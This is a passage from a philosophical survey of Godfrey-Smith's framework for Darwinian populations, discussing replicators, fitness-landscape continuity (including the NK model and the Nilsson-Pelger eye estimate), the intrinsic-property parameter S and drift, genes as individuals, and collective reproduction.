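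Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, offers a looser definition, under which one thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that accounts for the similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page, even though a machine makes the copy. Your thumb resembles your mother's but is not a replicate of it, because a scar on hers would not have appeared on yours. On this account, replication explains how differences pass from parent to offspring, but need not explain how each generation builds a body.

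Godfrey-Smith denies that selection requires replicators even in this loose sense. He argues that average height can evolve in a population in which no two individuals ever have the same height, provided offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. No height persists, so there is no type for selection to preserve. In Bourrat's numerical version, one individual has height 2 and leaves two offspring, another has height 4 and leaves four, and each offspring differs in height from its parent and siblings. The average height still rises from 3 to 3.38.

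Bourrat thinks this shows less than it seems to. If all the offspring had matched their parents exactly, their average would have been (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/6, or 3.33. Selection accounts for the rise to 3.33, and inaccurate transmission added the remaining 0.05. Bourrat treats inaccurate transmission as a form of mutation, which is a process separate from selection. He concludes that evolution by natural selection alone requires perfect inheritance, but evolution in which selection is one of several causes does not.

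This is a good way to work out how much each cause contributed to a change, but it doesn't mean that real populations must have replicators. Bourrat himself compares his pure case to a body moving without friction. A population that met his condition would also run out of variation, as in the example of perfect copying, so it could not keep producing new adaptations.

Dennett has a different complaint. Anyone can stipulate that tall individuals have tall offspring without any replicator, but a closer look at the causes might reveal one. He wants a sketch, even an imaginary one, of a mechanism that clearly contains no replicator.

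Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism that comes close to inheritance without replication. Its DNA directs the production of proteins and then breaks down. At the end of its life, the organism makes new DNA for its offspring by translating the proteins backwards, which no known organism can do. No unbroken chain of DNA molecules links parent and offspring, but by the definition in Godfrey-Smith's 2000 paper, the new DNA is still a replicate of the old, produced indirectly. He accepts this, and adds that if inheritance took a more tangled route through many intermediate forms, at some point only the whole network of causes could explain the resemblance. He needs a case of this kind but describes it only in outline.

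In the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of the origin of life, as Gabora describes it, a droplet contains a set of chain molecules, each of which speeds up the formation of another member of the set. No molecule copies itself, but together they make more of the whole set. As they accumulate, they press on the droplet's wall until part of it pinches off. If both parts contain at least one molecule of each kind, both can keep making the set. The offspring is only roughly like its parent, and a chance change in one droplet can pass to its descendants.

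This looks like what Dennett asked for, since inheritance happens without anything acting as a template. Gabora still calls these sets "primitive replicators", but grants that the name doesn't fit if replicators must have high fidelity. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave also argue that selection acted on molecules before replicators existed. Bourrat goes further in *From Survivors to Replicators*, where he simulates populations that begin without reproduction or heredity and evolve both, so that selection produces replicators rather than requiring them.

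As a fallback, Dennett argues that if Godfrey-Smith can allow marginal Darwinian populations, defenders of replicators can allow marginal cases in which "replicatorhood is close to zero". They can, but this gives up the claim that selection requires high fidelity. If replicatorhood can fall almost to zero while selection continues, it plays much the same role as Godfrey-Smith's fidelity parameter, H.

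Queller agrees that selection does not need highly faithful replicators. He similarly suggests that Dawkins could have counted organisms as "loose but good-enough replicators". Their copies are inexact, but accurate enough for selection on the parents to change the next generation.

Godfrey-Smith replies that sexual reproduction makes this difficult for Dawkins. In an asexual species, each individual has a single line of ancestors, so we can think of it as more of the same stock. A sexually produced individual combines two lines, each formed from others, and it can't simply continue both parents if they differ. Ten generations back, a person has up to 1,024 ancestors, who on average contributed about a thousandth of the genome each. No ancestor persists as a type over those generations, even though height may be highly heritable in each of them.

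The reply works against Dawkins, who used the concept of a replicator because he cared about persistence. It has less force against Queller, who can drop persistence and keep heritability. He would then be using "replicator" for what Godfrey-Smith calls a reproducer, something that makes new individuals and may need a partner to do so.

### The Williams-Dawkins conjecture

Sterelny concedes that some selection happens without replicators. But he defends his Williams-Dawkins conjecture that, in practice, populations capable of rich evolution depend on high-fidelity inheritance, and that every actual or feasible case of such inheritance depends, directly or indirectly, on replication.

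The error threshold supports the first part, at least where small departures from a successful design are harmful. For the second, Sterelny points to the machinery copying requires. A cell copies DNA by using an existing strand as a template and matching new letters directly against it. Godfrey-Smith's imaginary organism would need the machinery for this plus molecular machines to unfold each protein, read its sequence and turn it back into DNA. Godfrey-Smith agrees that such a system is probably not biochemically possible. In the 2000 paper he had already granted that inheritance without replicators might only have a limited role "in worlds like ours". He cited the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who cautiously argued that, given how chemistry works, only template copying of nucleic acids can reliably transmit an open-ended range of states.

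However, the word "indirectly" makes the conjecture hard to refute. Sterelny accepts that human culture probably achieves high fidelity without replication, but counts it as an indirect case because it relies on minds that evolved through genes. Any inheritance system that evolved in living things on Earth would also count as an indirect case, since all known organisms inherit through nucleic acids. The direct version is easier to test, but it is false if Sterelny is right about culture.

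Sterelny suggests that Godfrey-Smith could build the conjecture into his space by stipulating that high values of H depend on high-fidelity replication. This would be a mistake, because it would turn an empirical claim into part of the measuring scale. If chemists made droplets that accurately passed on thousands of independent differences without a template, the droplets should score high on H and count against the conjecture. Under Sterelny's stipulation, they would score low however accurately they passed on those differences.

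Godfrey-Smith's argument about height shows that natural selection can occur without replicators, but not that a population without them could evolve anything as complex as an eye. The biochemical evidence gives some reason to doubt that it could, but that evidence comes only from Earth, where every known organism uses the same kind of template. Experiments on other chemical systems could show whether complex adaptations require such a template or whether life on Earth just happened to use one.

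## Continuity of the fitness landscape

Accurate copying can preserve small improvements only if they occur. C, the continuity of the fitness landscape, is the degree to which small changes in a member's character lead to small changes in its fitness. If C is high, a slightly altered organism usually does about as well as its parent, and many slight alterations can add up to a large one. If C is very low, Dennett writes, populations "will get stuck on inefficient or ineffective arrangements".

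Lewontin (1978) described the same property in *Adaptation* and also called it continuity. For example, a very slight change in the shape of a fin must not make a fish attractive to new predators. He paired continuity with "quasi-independence", which means that a trait can change in many ways, some of which leave the organism's other traits intact. He thought complex organisms could not have evolved without both. Of the two, only continuity is among Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions.

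Selection can raise fitness easily even when continuity (C) is low. Suppose ten mutations each double fitness, whatever order they occur in. C is low by the definition because each small change has a large effect, yet selection can accumulate all ten and raise fitness 1,024-fold. Selection gets stuck when every available change lowers fitness. Burian describes C as roughly the smoothness or ruggedness of the landscape, which is closer to what determines whether selection gets stuck.

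### Nilsson and Pelger's eye

The best-known example of a smooth climb is the model of eye evolution in Nilsson and Pelger's *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). The model begins with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. This patch can detect how bright the surroundings are, but little about where the light comes from.

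The patch first sinks into a cup, whose walls shade some of the cells from light on one side. Once the cup is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing the opening sharpens the image more than further deepening does, as in a pinhole camera. But a narrow opening lets in little light, so a lens then starts to help. It forms as the protein in the transparent material near the opening gradually becomes denser and bends light more strongly. The result is a focused eye like a fish's.

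Nilsson and Pelger divided this transformation into 1,829 changes of 1% in a length, a width or a protein density, which multiply to a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. They then used the breeder's equation, assuming a heritability of 0.5, weak selection and little variation, so that the average changed by only 0.005% per generation. Solving 1.00005^n = 80 million gives n ≈ 364,000 generations, or less than half a million years for an animal that breeds once a year.

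*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical calculation and did not involve evolving a population in a computer, although people sometimes describe it as a simulation. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a later tool that lets users vary the assumptions, and its preliminary results support the original estimate.

The model involves continuity at two steps. Nilsson and Pelger used optics to calculate that small changes in the eye's structure produce small gains in resolution. As Sterelny notes, they assumed that small gains in resolution produce small gains in fitness. This assumption is plausible for an animal that benefits from seeing a little better, but the calculation does not test it. The model also assumes that the animal already has light-sensitive cells and whatever nerves it needs to use a sharper image.

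With a heritability of 0.05 instead of 0.5, Nilsson and Pelger's estimate would rise to about 3.6 million generations, which is still short by geological standards. A break in the path would matter much more, because if the image had to blur before it could sharpen further, selection for sharpness would oppose that step however long it continued. Nilsson and Pelger showed that at least one path has no such break, but not how smooth the rest of the landscape is.

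### The NK model

Researchers can use Kauffman's NK model to adjust how rugged a fitness landscape is. Hordijk, Kauffman and Stadler call it the most widely used model of this kind. N is the number of genes or traits. Kauffman and Johnsen explain that K is the number of other genes or traits that affect each one's contribution to fitness.

The landscape assigns a fitness to every string of N sites, each of which can be 0 or 1. Each site has K partners and a table with a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of its own state and its partners' states. A string's fitness is the average of the numbers its sites get from their tables. Two strings are neighbours if they differ at one site, and a string is a peak if it is fitter than all its neighbours.

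With two sites that affect each other, N is 2 and K is 1. The tables might give these values:

| String | Site 1 contributes | Site 2 contributes | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both 00 and 11 are peaks. A population of 00 strings would do better as 11, but either single change makes it worse.

If K is 0, there are no such traps. Each site has a better state regardless of the other sites' states, so switching a site from its worse state to its better one always improves the string. With ten sites, there are 1,024 strings and only one peak.

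If K is 9, each of the ten sites depends on all the others, so changing one site gives all ten contributions new random values. A string's fitness is then independent of its neighbours' fitness. Kauffman and Levin (1987) analysed this random case in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*. A string and its ten neighbours are equally likely to be the fittest of the eleven, so the chance that a given string is a peak is 1/11. The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^10/11, or about 93.

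Climbs on a random landscape are short. Kauffman and Levin considered chains of amino acids, which have 20 options at each position. A chain of 10 has 190 neighbours, and a population that takes the first improvement it finds will reach a peak in at most seven or eight steps on average, even if it starts at the lowest fitness. For a chain of 100, with 1,900 neighbours, the figure is about 11. Always choosing the best neighbour shortens the climb to fewer than two steps on average.

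The peaks also get lower as the number of interacting sites grows. Averaging many random contributions brings the fitness of most strings close to 0.5, and a typical peak is only the best of N + 1 such strings. A typical peak has a fitness of about 0.64 with ten sites and about 0.57 with 100 sites that all affect one another. Kauffman and Levin found the same tendency in a wide class of systems.

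They compared the random case with the way antibodies improve during an infection. The cells that make antibodies mutate, and those whose antibodies bind more tightly multiply faster. The relevant stretch of DNA has about 1,000 neighbours, so the theory predicts at most about ten improvements, and the data showed six to eight changes. This agreement is weak evidence that the landscape is random, because the antibodies already bind reasonably well at the start and a smoother landscape could also allow a short climb.

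### Correlation between neighbours

Kauffman and Levin thought that most real landscapes are correlated, meaning that neighbours tend to have similar fitness. The strength of this correlation is one measurable version of C.

In the NK model it is easy to calculate. Changing one site redraws that site's contribution and, on average, K others. The remaining N − K − 1 contributions stay the same. Since all the contributions are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the fitnesses of neighbouring strings is the share that stays the same:

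correlation = 1 − (K + 1)/N

With ten sites, the correlation is 0.9 when K is 0, 0.5 when K is 4, and 0 when K is 9. For a real population, biologists could estimate this correlation by introducing one mutation into each of many variants and comparing fitness before and after.

However, the correlation between a parent's fitness and a mutant's does not determine how many peaks the landscape has. Two sites that do not interact also give a correlation of 0.5, because changing one of them redraws half the total fitness, yet their landscape has a single peak. Ten sites that each interact with four others (K = 4) give the same correlation but usually have several peaks. The correlation may therefore not be enough to tell whether selection will get stuck.

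### O'Connor's objection

O'Connor compares two landscapes to show what a single score for C can hide. One is moderately continuous throughout, while about half of the other is completely flat and the rest is rugged. If C is an average, both could have the same score.

Two landscapes can have the same average difference in fitness between neighbours but affect populations differently. For example, the difference might be 0.1 everywhere on the first landscape, and 0 on one half of the second and 0.2 on the other half, so that both average 0.1. A population on the first landscape might improve steadily for a long time. On the second, a population on the flat half would drift without improving, while one on the rugged half could soon reach a poor peak and stay there.

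Replacing numbers with "high" and "low" would not help, because neither landscape is obviously more continuous. O'Connor suggests that telling them apart might take two, four or 20 measurements. The same worry applies to H, V and α. It is unclear, for example, what a single value of H should measure, because a population may transmit some traits much more faithfully than others, and in a sexual population a trait may disappear for a generation and then return.

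Godfrey-Smith had already addressed part of this in the book, where he wrote that "the space is intended as a heuristic device" and that a feature can be important even if a single number cannot easily capture it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the scores are hard to measure, but not to O'Connor's, because her two landscapes would differ in a relevant way even if we knew everything about them.

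Treating the space as only a heuristic means accepting that nobody can use a population's scores to calculate what it will evolve, and that some comparisons of C have no answer. Comparisons that hold across the whole landscape are still possible. For example, an NK landscape with K = 0 is more continuous than one of the same size with K = 9, whichever part we examine. O'Connor also thinks the space remains useful as a broad framework. She doubts that adding dimensions would improve it, because that would make it less simple, and simplicity is one of its main virtues.

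A partial remedy is to score C only for the variants a population could soon reach. A population on the flat half of O'Connor's second landscape would then score differently from one on the rugged half. This makes C a property of a population at a particular time, which suits a scheme meant to classify populations. C could then change as the population evolves, even if the landscape stayed the same.

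### Which changes count as small

Any measure of C also needs a definition of a small change. Kauffman and Levin stress that the way mutation works determines which variants are neighbours. For example, if a single step on a random landscape of ten sites can change either one site or two, each string has 10 + 45 = 55 neighbours instead of 10. The expected number of peaks where selection can get stuck then falls from 93 to 1,024/56, or about 18, even though every string's fitness is unchanged.

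The choice of characters also matters. Pigliucci notes in *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces* that even the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 paper introducing adaptive landscapes contained diagrams that cannot refer to the same concept. O'Connor defines C by changes in the organism's observable characters, while Burian thinks the comparison with ruggedness works especially well for changes in genes. A small change in genes does not always produce a small change in observable characters. Nilsson and Pelger's landscape is smooth when its axes are the depth of the cup and the density of the lens, but a single altered letter of DNA might change the depth by 1% or prevent the eye from forming.

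C therefore depends on how organisms develop as well as on which traits their environment favors. A population can use a smooth landscape of shapes if development turns most mutations into slight changes of shape, but can make little use of it if most mutations disrupt several organs at once. Kauffman and Levin point out that the landscape itself also shifts as conditions change and other species evolve.

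### Neutral networks and measured landscapes

Real genomes have thousands or millions of sites, so there may be a route around a valley that looks unavoidable in a drawing with only two horizontal dimensions. But extra dimensions alone do not keep a population from getting stuck on a local peak in a random landscape. In the random model, increasing the number of sites from ten to 100 lowers the chance that a given string is a peak from 1/11 to 1/101, but the expected number of peaks rises from 93 to about 10^28, and climbs remain short.

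Neutral networks can help more. These are sets of variants with roughly equal fitness, connected by single mutations. Kauffman and Levin's calculation excludes them because it assumes, for simplicity, that no two variants have the same fitness. John Maynard Smith argued in 1970 that proteins can evolve step by step if each working protein has, on average, more than one working neighbour. Sergey Gavrilets later developed the idea for landscapes in which variants are either viable or not. If viability is random and each variant has 3,000 neighbours, a large connected network appears once slightly more than one variant in 3,000 is viable.

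Viability is not random in real molecules, but when Peter Schuster and his colleagues computed how RNA sequences fold, they still found that very many sequences fold into the same shape. For common shapes, these sequences form networks that stretch across the space of possible sequences. A population can drift along a network without losing fitness until it is one mutation away from a better shape, which selection then favours. The flat half of O'Connor's landscape could therefore let a trapped population escape or leave it unable to improve, depending on what borders it.

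Biologists have also begun to measure landscapes directly. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and his colleagues studied five mutations that together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them. A population that started with none of the mutations could still acquire all five by following one of those 18 orders.

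A much larger 2023 study by Andrei Papkou and his colleagues measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of a gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in the presence of an antibiotic. The variants covered nearly all combinations of DNA letters at nine positions. The landscape had 514 peaks. By Kauffman and Levin's formula, a random landscape of that size would have 4^9/28, or about 9,400, though the comparison is rough because measurement error hides small differences in fitness. Despite the many peaks, many paths to the highest ones rose in fitness at every step, and chance strongly influenced which peak a population reached.

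These results make it less safe to infer from a low C that a population will get stuck. A landscape can have hundreds of peaks and still offer many routes to the best ones, so counting peaks or averaging over neighbours may not show whether a population can reach them. But nine positions in one gene are a tiny part of a genome, and they were tested against only one antibiotic. Nobody has measured a landscape for anything as complex as an eye.

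## Dependence of reproductive success on intrinsic properties

S measures how far differences in reproductive success within a population depend on intrinsic differences between its members. When they depend on luck and location instead, the population may evolve very little, even if traits are inherited accurately and the fitness landscape is smooth.

Godfrey-Smith defines an intrinsic property of a thing as one that does not depend on the existence and arrangement of other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example and contrasts it with weight, which is extrinsic because it depends on how we interact with the world. An organism's chemical composition is intrinsic, while its location and its being someone's cousin are extrinsic. The entry warns that this intuitive contrast may conflate several distinctions, and some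 of the disputes about S support that warning.

S measures how much differences in reproductive success within a population depend on differences in its members' intrinsic properties. Every plant needs external light, but if all the plants in a meadow get the same sun and the taller ones set more seed, the difference in seed comes from height and S is high. Dennett says the letter stands roughly for "supervenience", a philosopher's word for one set of facts fixing another. If S were exactly 1, two members with identical intrinsic properties would always have the same number of offspring.

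In Godfrey-Smith's example of low S, lightning strikes one of two individuals who are very similar internally, and the other goes on to have a large family.

### Inherited location

Offspring don't inherit a lightning strike, so differences in reproductive success caused by lightning produce no evolutionary change. Location is a harder case because offspring can inherit it. A brushtail possum, for example, is usually born close to where its parents were born. Suppose half the possums in a population live in a rich valley and leave three young each, while the other half live on a poor ridge and leave one each (ignoring sex for simplicity). If location is the trait, all three classical conditions hold, and the valley's share of the population rises from a half to three quarters in one generation.

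Godfrey-Smith accepts that location evolves here, but he thinks that apart from "this physical wandering, not much can happen". The population becomes denser in good places and sparser in bad ones, but the valley possums are the same sort of animal as before. A slightly better eye can lead to a still better one, whereas a possum that moves to the valley gains access only to the valley and the places next to it. The same limit applies to body cells, whose low S also comes from location.

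### Selection and drift

Biologists often describe drift statistically, as random departures from each type's expected number of offspring. Bourrat (2016), in *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, looks for a physical explanation of these departures, starting from S. On his account, change is selection when intrinsic differences produce the differences in reproduction, and drift when extrinsic differences produce them. This distinction holds even in a deterministic world, because physical laws can fully determine a lightning strike without the strike depending on the intrinsic properties of the animal it hits.

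It also explains why drift usually matters less in large populations. If red and blue beetles of equal ability are scattered over good and bad patches of ground, their success depends on where they land. With two beetles of each colour, both reds could easily land on good patches and both blues on bad ones. With a million beetles, about the same share of each colour lands on good patches, so location gives neither colour much advantage.

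A large population doesn't guarantee that reproductive success depends on intrinsic properties. Bourrat gives a counterexample, which he credits to Sterelny. Wind blows a huge number of dandelion seeds, half of one type and half of another, over bare rock with only two fertile patches, each with room for one seed. Half the time, both patches go to the same type and the other type disappears, however many seeds there were.

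Godfrey-Smith also links drift to the continuity of the fitness landscape (C): "What looks most like drift is low C and low S". If tiny accidents inside an organism have large effects on its reproduction, the result may look random. Bourrat objects that a small intrinsic difference is still an intrinsic difference, so by Godfrey-Smith's own criterion its effects belong to selection. Low C makes selection unlikely to build a lensed eye, but it doesn't show that selection is absent. Bourrat seems right, since the earlier example of ten fitness-doubling mutations combined low C with very strong selection.

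Burian draws the broader lesson from Godfrey-Smith's treatment that selection and drift differ in the values of parameters that vary more or less continuously, and are not two opposed forces. A population can therefore lie anywhere between them.

S can be high even in the lightning example, which is meant to illustrate low S. An animal that survives a strike has burns, which are intrinsic, and if it then has fewer offspring because of them, the difference in reproduction is due to an intrinsic difference. Bourrat compares this with two animals in a bushfire, one of which escapes because it carries a gene that predisposes it to flee. In both cases one animal is burnt and the other is not, but only the bushfire is a case of selection.

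Bourrat addresses this problem by requiring properties to be invariable as well as intrinsic, so they must stay the same over a stated range of circumstances and a stated period. The gene meets this requirement, but the burns do not, and neither does the fat that an animal loses fighting off a disease it happened to catch. Bourrat accepts that the line between selection and drift then depends on which circumstances and period we choose. *Fitness as a Function* avoids the word "intrinsic" and instead counts a cause as accidental if it is random with respect to the genetic differences under selection.

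Jeler recently objected, in *Two kinds of drift?*, that selection can favour rarity even though it is an extrinsic property, since it depends on what everyone else is like. Predators that look for the most common colour of snail, for example, will spare the rare one. This is a good counterexample to the rule that extrinsic differences produce only drift, but it is a weaker objection to S. All the snails in one population live among nearly the same mix of colours, so whether a snail is rare depends on its own colour, and the difference in survival still comes from an intrinsic difference.

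Jeler reserves the label "circumstantial" for extrinsic properties that don't arise in this way and that no intrinsic property causes. Being under a cow's hoof is an example, if cows tread on brown and yellow snails for reasons unrelated to colour. He also argues for a second kind of drift, in which a heritable trait affects reproduction only with a certain probability. Two identical individuals in identical circumstances could then have different numbers of offspring. Neither intrinsic nor extrinsic differences would explain the gap, and S doesn't account for such a case.

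### Two readings of S

The definition of S leaves open what S is a share of. An invented example shows why this matters. In an asexual population, half the members are type A and half are type B, and offspring match their parents exactly. Because of an intrinsic difference, As average 2.2 offspring and Bs 1.8. The actual numbers vary by chance around these averages, following a Poisson distribution, so each type's variance equals its mean.

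Let S be the share of the variance in offspring number that intrinsic differences explain. Each type's average is 0.2 away from the overall mean of 2, so the difference between types contributes a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. Luck contributes a variance of 2.2 among the As and 1.8 among the Bs, or 2.0 on average. S is therefore 0.04/2.04, or about 2%, which puts this population very close to pure drift.

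Yet type A's expected share of the next generation is 2.2/(2.2 + 1.8), or 55%. If the population is large and nothing else changes, A passes 99% after 23 generations. The chance that A ends the first generation as the rarer type is about four in a million with 1,000 parents and about one in four with 20. The share of variance is 2% in both populations, so on this reading S doesn't distinguish a population where selection is almost certain to make A more common from one where chance often makes A rarer.

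S could instead measure how much of the gap between the types' average success is due to their intrinsic difference. With 1,000 parents, nearly all of the gap is due to that difference, but with 20, much of it may be luck. This reading is much better for separating selection from drift. Godfrey-Smith's wording fits the first reading more naturally, because it is about differences between individuals. On that reading, though, it isn't generally true that little can happen when circumstances account for most of the differences in success. Selection among As and Bs is effective in a large population because luck falls on many individuals independently and averages out, which doesn't happen among the dandelions because only two seeds ever grow.

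### Sterelny's objections

Sterelny doubts that intrinsic differences have any special importance. He first questions whether the idea of an intrinsic trait is well defined. A rat's food preferences depend on its mother and its early experience as well as its genes, so it is unclear whether they are intrinsic. His second example is the gerygone, a small songbird that builds a camouflaged, pouched nest. Sterelny thinks the bird probably has an inner template only for the starting point and the materials, and that the growing nest then prompts each further step.

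The courtship display of the great crested grebe may work in the same way. Each bird has a set of responses triggered by its partner's last move, and neither has the whole routine in its head. A grebe's ability to perform the display therefore has its basis partly in another grebe, unlike a crystal glass's disposition to shatter, which has its basis in the glass itself.

He then distinguishes relations that merely happen to an animal from relations that it makes and maintains. Termites live in elaborate structures and networks of social relationships, and beavers live in well-protected lodges behind deep dams. None of these is an intrinsic property of the animal. Yet some ancestral beavers must have left more young than others because they had better dams and lodges, and selection on such differences led to the dams beavers build today. If S is supposed to indicate where evolution can build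 something, these cases look like serious exceptions.

Godfrey-Smith's answer to the first of these examples is that a preference is an intrinsic trait whatever caused it, and that its causes matter only to whether offspring inherit it. This is hard to combine with Bourrat's repair. If two rats differ in their preferences only because of what they happened to encounter when young, Bourrat would presumably treat the difference like the burns.

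He admits that the display is more awkward. On Sterelny's account, a male grebe has only conditional rules, such as making move 2 on seeing move 1 and move 4 on seeing move 3, and the female's rules interlock with his. His rules are intrinsic to him, but his full sequence of moves is not, because it needs her prompts. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we should describe the trait differently. Like the partnership of ants and acacias, the display needs a co-evolutionary origin explanation, not a direct one, because evolution built two sets of rules and the display appears only when the two sets interact.

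The comparison with ants and acacias is inexact. Godfrey-Smith defined co-evolutionary explanations as involving two or more Darwinian populations, but male and female grebes belong to one, since every male has a mother and may have daughters. The definition has to be broadened to cover two traits that evolve in a single population. This seems harmless, but he doesn't mention it.

Jeler's reply does not deal with beaver dams, termite mounds or the gerygone's nest, and a co-evolutionary explanation doesn't work for the dam, because mud and sticks do not evolve. He could instead extend what he says about preferences. If one beaver builds a better dam than another because of how its brain and body work, the difference in their success is due to an intrinsic difference that acts through the dam. Bourrat's account allows for this, since it attributes to selection any difference in success that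 intrinsic properties ultimately cause. Jeler makes the same allowance for animals that live in better habitat because they prefer it.

On this view, S is high in a beaver population if the dams differ because the builders do, and low if some beavers came across better streams. A young beaver that takes over its parents' dam is in the same position as a possum born in the valley. The same treatment fits the nest, with the half-built nest in the role of the grebe's partner. Termites are a harder case because a termite's success depends so much on what other termites do, but early termites could still have differed in inherited tendencies to build and cooperate.

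Sterelny would probably not be satisfied. He complains that describing such cases as the evolution of ordinary organisms replaces the effect that drove the change with its "proximal shadow". We would record the beaver's building behaviour but leave out the pond that kept predators away. This is a fair complaint about what a full explanation should include, but it gives no reason to assign beavers a low S.

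Sterelny proposes applying the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic to the causes of resemblance between parents and offspring, instead of to the traits themselves. Possums resemble their parents in location because of where they are born, and this resemblance has little effect on their evolution. Beavers resemble their parents in the dams they build largely because of the beavers' intrinsic properties. Sterelny argues that the inside of an organism is usually buffered and predictable while the outside is not, so relational traits develop reliably only where animals can manage and protect them. He thinks such cases are neither rare nor unimportant.

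Under this proposal, S remains distinct from H, the measure of fidelity, because possums can inherit location very faithfully and H would not explain why so little follows from that. The proposal also separates the dam from the valley without having to settle whether dams are intrinsic. The rat is now the difficult case. A pup that learns its tastes from its mother resembles her because of something in her but outside the pup, and Sterelny doesn't say which side of his line that falls on.

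### Genes as Darwinian individuals

The value of S also depends on what we treat as the individual. Queller discusses the sickle cell gene, which has two versions. In a malarial region, people with two copies of one version are vulnerable to malaria, people with two copies of the other get sickle cell disease, and people with one of each avoid both. Carrying one of each is an intrinsic property of a person, but if we treat a single gene copy as the individual, the other copy is part of its environment, so two identical copies can differ greatly in reproductive success.

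Queller nevertheless argues that genes make good Darwinian individuals. They vary, compete and pass on their structure more faithfully than organisms do. He thinks their fitness landscape is about as smooth as the organisms' landscape, which derives from it. A gene's success depends on its intrinsic character, because different versions of the gene have different effects and selection acts on those effects.

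Godfrey-Smith's main difficulty with genes was that nobody can count them. Williams's definition, which Dawkins shared, requires selection on a stretch of DNA to be "several" or "many" times stronger than its rate of change, and some stretches meet the first threshold but not the second. Genes in this sense also overlap and lie inside one another, and a change in the environment can instantly create some and abolish others. Queller's single-letter sites avoid these problems because they have definite borders and each has exactly 2N copies in a population of N people.

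Godfrey-Smith replies that this lowers both S and C. How many copies a letter leaves depends heavily on the rest of the genome, including adjacent letters, all of which is extrinsic to it. C concerns whether small changes have small effects, which is hard even to ask when there are only four letters and nothing in between. About all one can ask is whether swaps between chemically similar letters (A and G, or C and T) matter less than other swaps.

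Queller had already noticed the problem with S. The best letter at a minor site may disappear because it is close to a harmful letter at a more important site. He prefers to say that the minor site still makes its own contribution but happens to be in a bad location, much as a fit animal may be born in a habitat where its line will die out.

The strength of this defence depends on how S is read. If S is a share of variance, the S of a single letter must usually be tiny. But in a sexual species, chromosomes exchange parts in every generation, so copies of one letter end up with many different neighbours, whose effects tend to average out, like the luck of the As and Bs. The letter's own average effect can then determine whether it spreads. In an asexual species, the neighbours stay the same, so their effects don't average out in this way. The problem with C remains on either reading.

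Genes could also be defined as larger units, perhaps long enough to code for a protein. S and C would then rise again, and a direct origin explanation could account for a gene with a new function, but genes would again be hard to count. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is still the better option for Queller's side because of selfish genetic elements, which spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. Godfrey-Smith had already accepted these elements as Darwinian individuals, and Queller had objected that accepting only them is inconsistent because they score about the same as other genes.

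Godfrey-Smith concedes that Queller's objection is a problem and answers it for some selfish elements. Genes that get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm often belong to a large block of DNA in which an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome, prevents the usual exchange of parts. LINE transposons copy themselves around the genome as whole units. Both kinds of element have clearer boundaries than ordinary genes, which is a reason to treat them differently. Queller's objection still applies to selfish elements without such boundaries.

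## Reproduction, and populations that lack or lose it

Parents and offspring, like genes, can be hard to count. We measure H by comparing offspring with their parents, and S and α by comparing how many offspring different members have. Assigning these scores therefore requires knowing which things are parents, which are their offspring, and how many there are of each.

For some plants, there is no agreed way to tell reproduction from growth. An aspen sends up new stems from its roots, so one seed can become a whole grove. Suppose a grove has 1,000 stems and has produced no seedlings, while a neighbouring aspen has one stem and has produced three seedlings. The neighbour has three offspring either way, but the grove has none if new stems count as growth and 999 descendants if they count as offspring. Sterelny calls counting plants "a horrible problem". He adds that mutations can arise as a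 plant grows, so one plant may have genetically different branches that can each reproduce. When a herd of buffalo splits, it is similarly unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have.

### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproduction

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproduction. A simple reproducer makes new individuals with its own machinery and has no parts that can do the same. The standard example is a bacterium that splits in two. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, as an animal has cells that divide. A scaffolded reproducer depends on machinery outside itself. A virus multiplies only when an infected cell copies it, and chromosomes also rely on the cell around them.

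Queller read this scheme as ranking scaffolded reproducers as less Darwinian, and objected. Cowbirds leave other species to raise their young, and males rely on the cellular machinery that females put into eggs, yet nobody doubts that both are Darwinian individuals. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never ranked scaffolded reproducers lower. Their ability to reproduce is fragile, since it disappears if the scaffolding does, but while the scaffolding is there they can, like HIV, evolve as well as anything else.

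### Bottlenecks, germ lines and integration

Growth and reproduction are hardest to tell apart in collectives, because the parts multiply in both cases. Godfrey-Smith therefore gave collective reproducers a second space, with three dimensions of its own:

- B, for bottleneck, is how far a new collective starts from a narrow stage, at the extreme a single cell.
- G, for germ line, is how far only some of the parts can give rise to new collectives.
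- I, for integration, covers the division of labour, how much the parts depend on one another, and whether the collective keeps up a boundary with the outside.

The bottleneck matters because it increases the variation among offspring, on which selection can act. Suppose half the cells of a parent carry a mutation, and each offspring starts from n cells picked at random. The variance among offspring in the share of mutant cells is then 0.25/n. If n is 1, the variance is 0.25, and every offspring is either entirely mutant or entirely normal. If n is 100, the variance is 0.0025, a hundredth as much, and about 95% of the offspring are between 40% and 60% mutant. Most of the variation is then inside each offspring, where the cells can compete with one another.

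Dennett describes humans as being in the paradigm corner of the diagram and sharing important affinities with oaks and Volvox (a green alga that forms hollow balls of cells), but not with aspens or buffalo herds. The rough scores below come from the biology of each case, not from the diagram.

| Collective | B | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | High: starts as one fertilised egg | High: only eggs and sperm found new bodies | High: organs cannot live apart |
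| Oak | High: an acorn's embryo starts as one cell | Low: many branches can flower | Fairly high: leaves and roots need each other |
| Volvox | High: a new ball starts from one cell | High: most cells never found a new ball | Middling: few kinds of cell |
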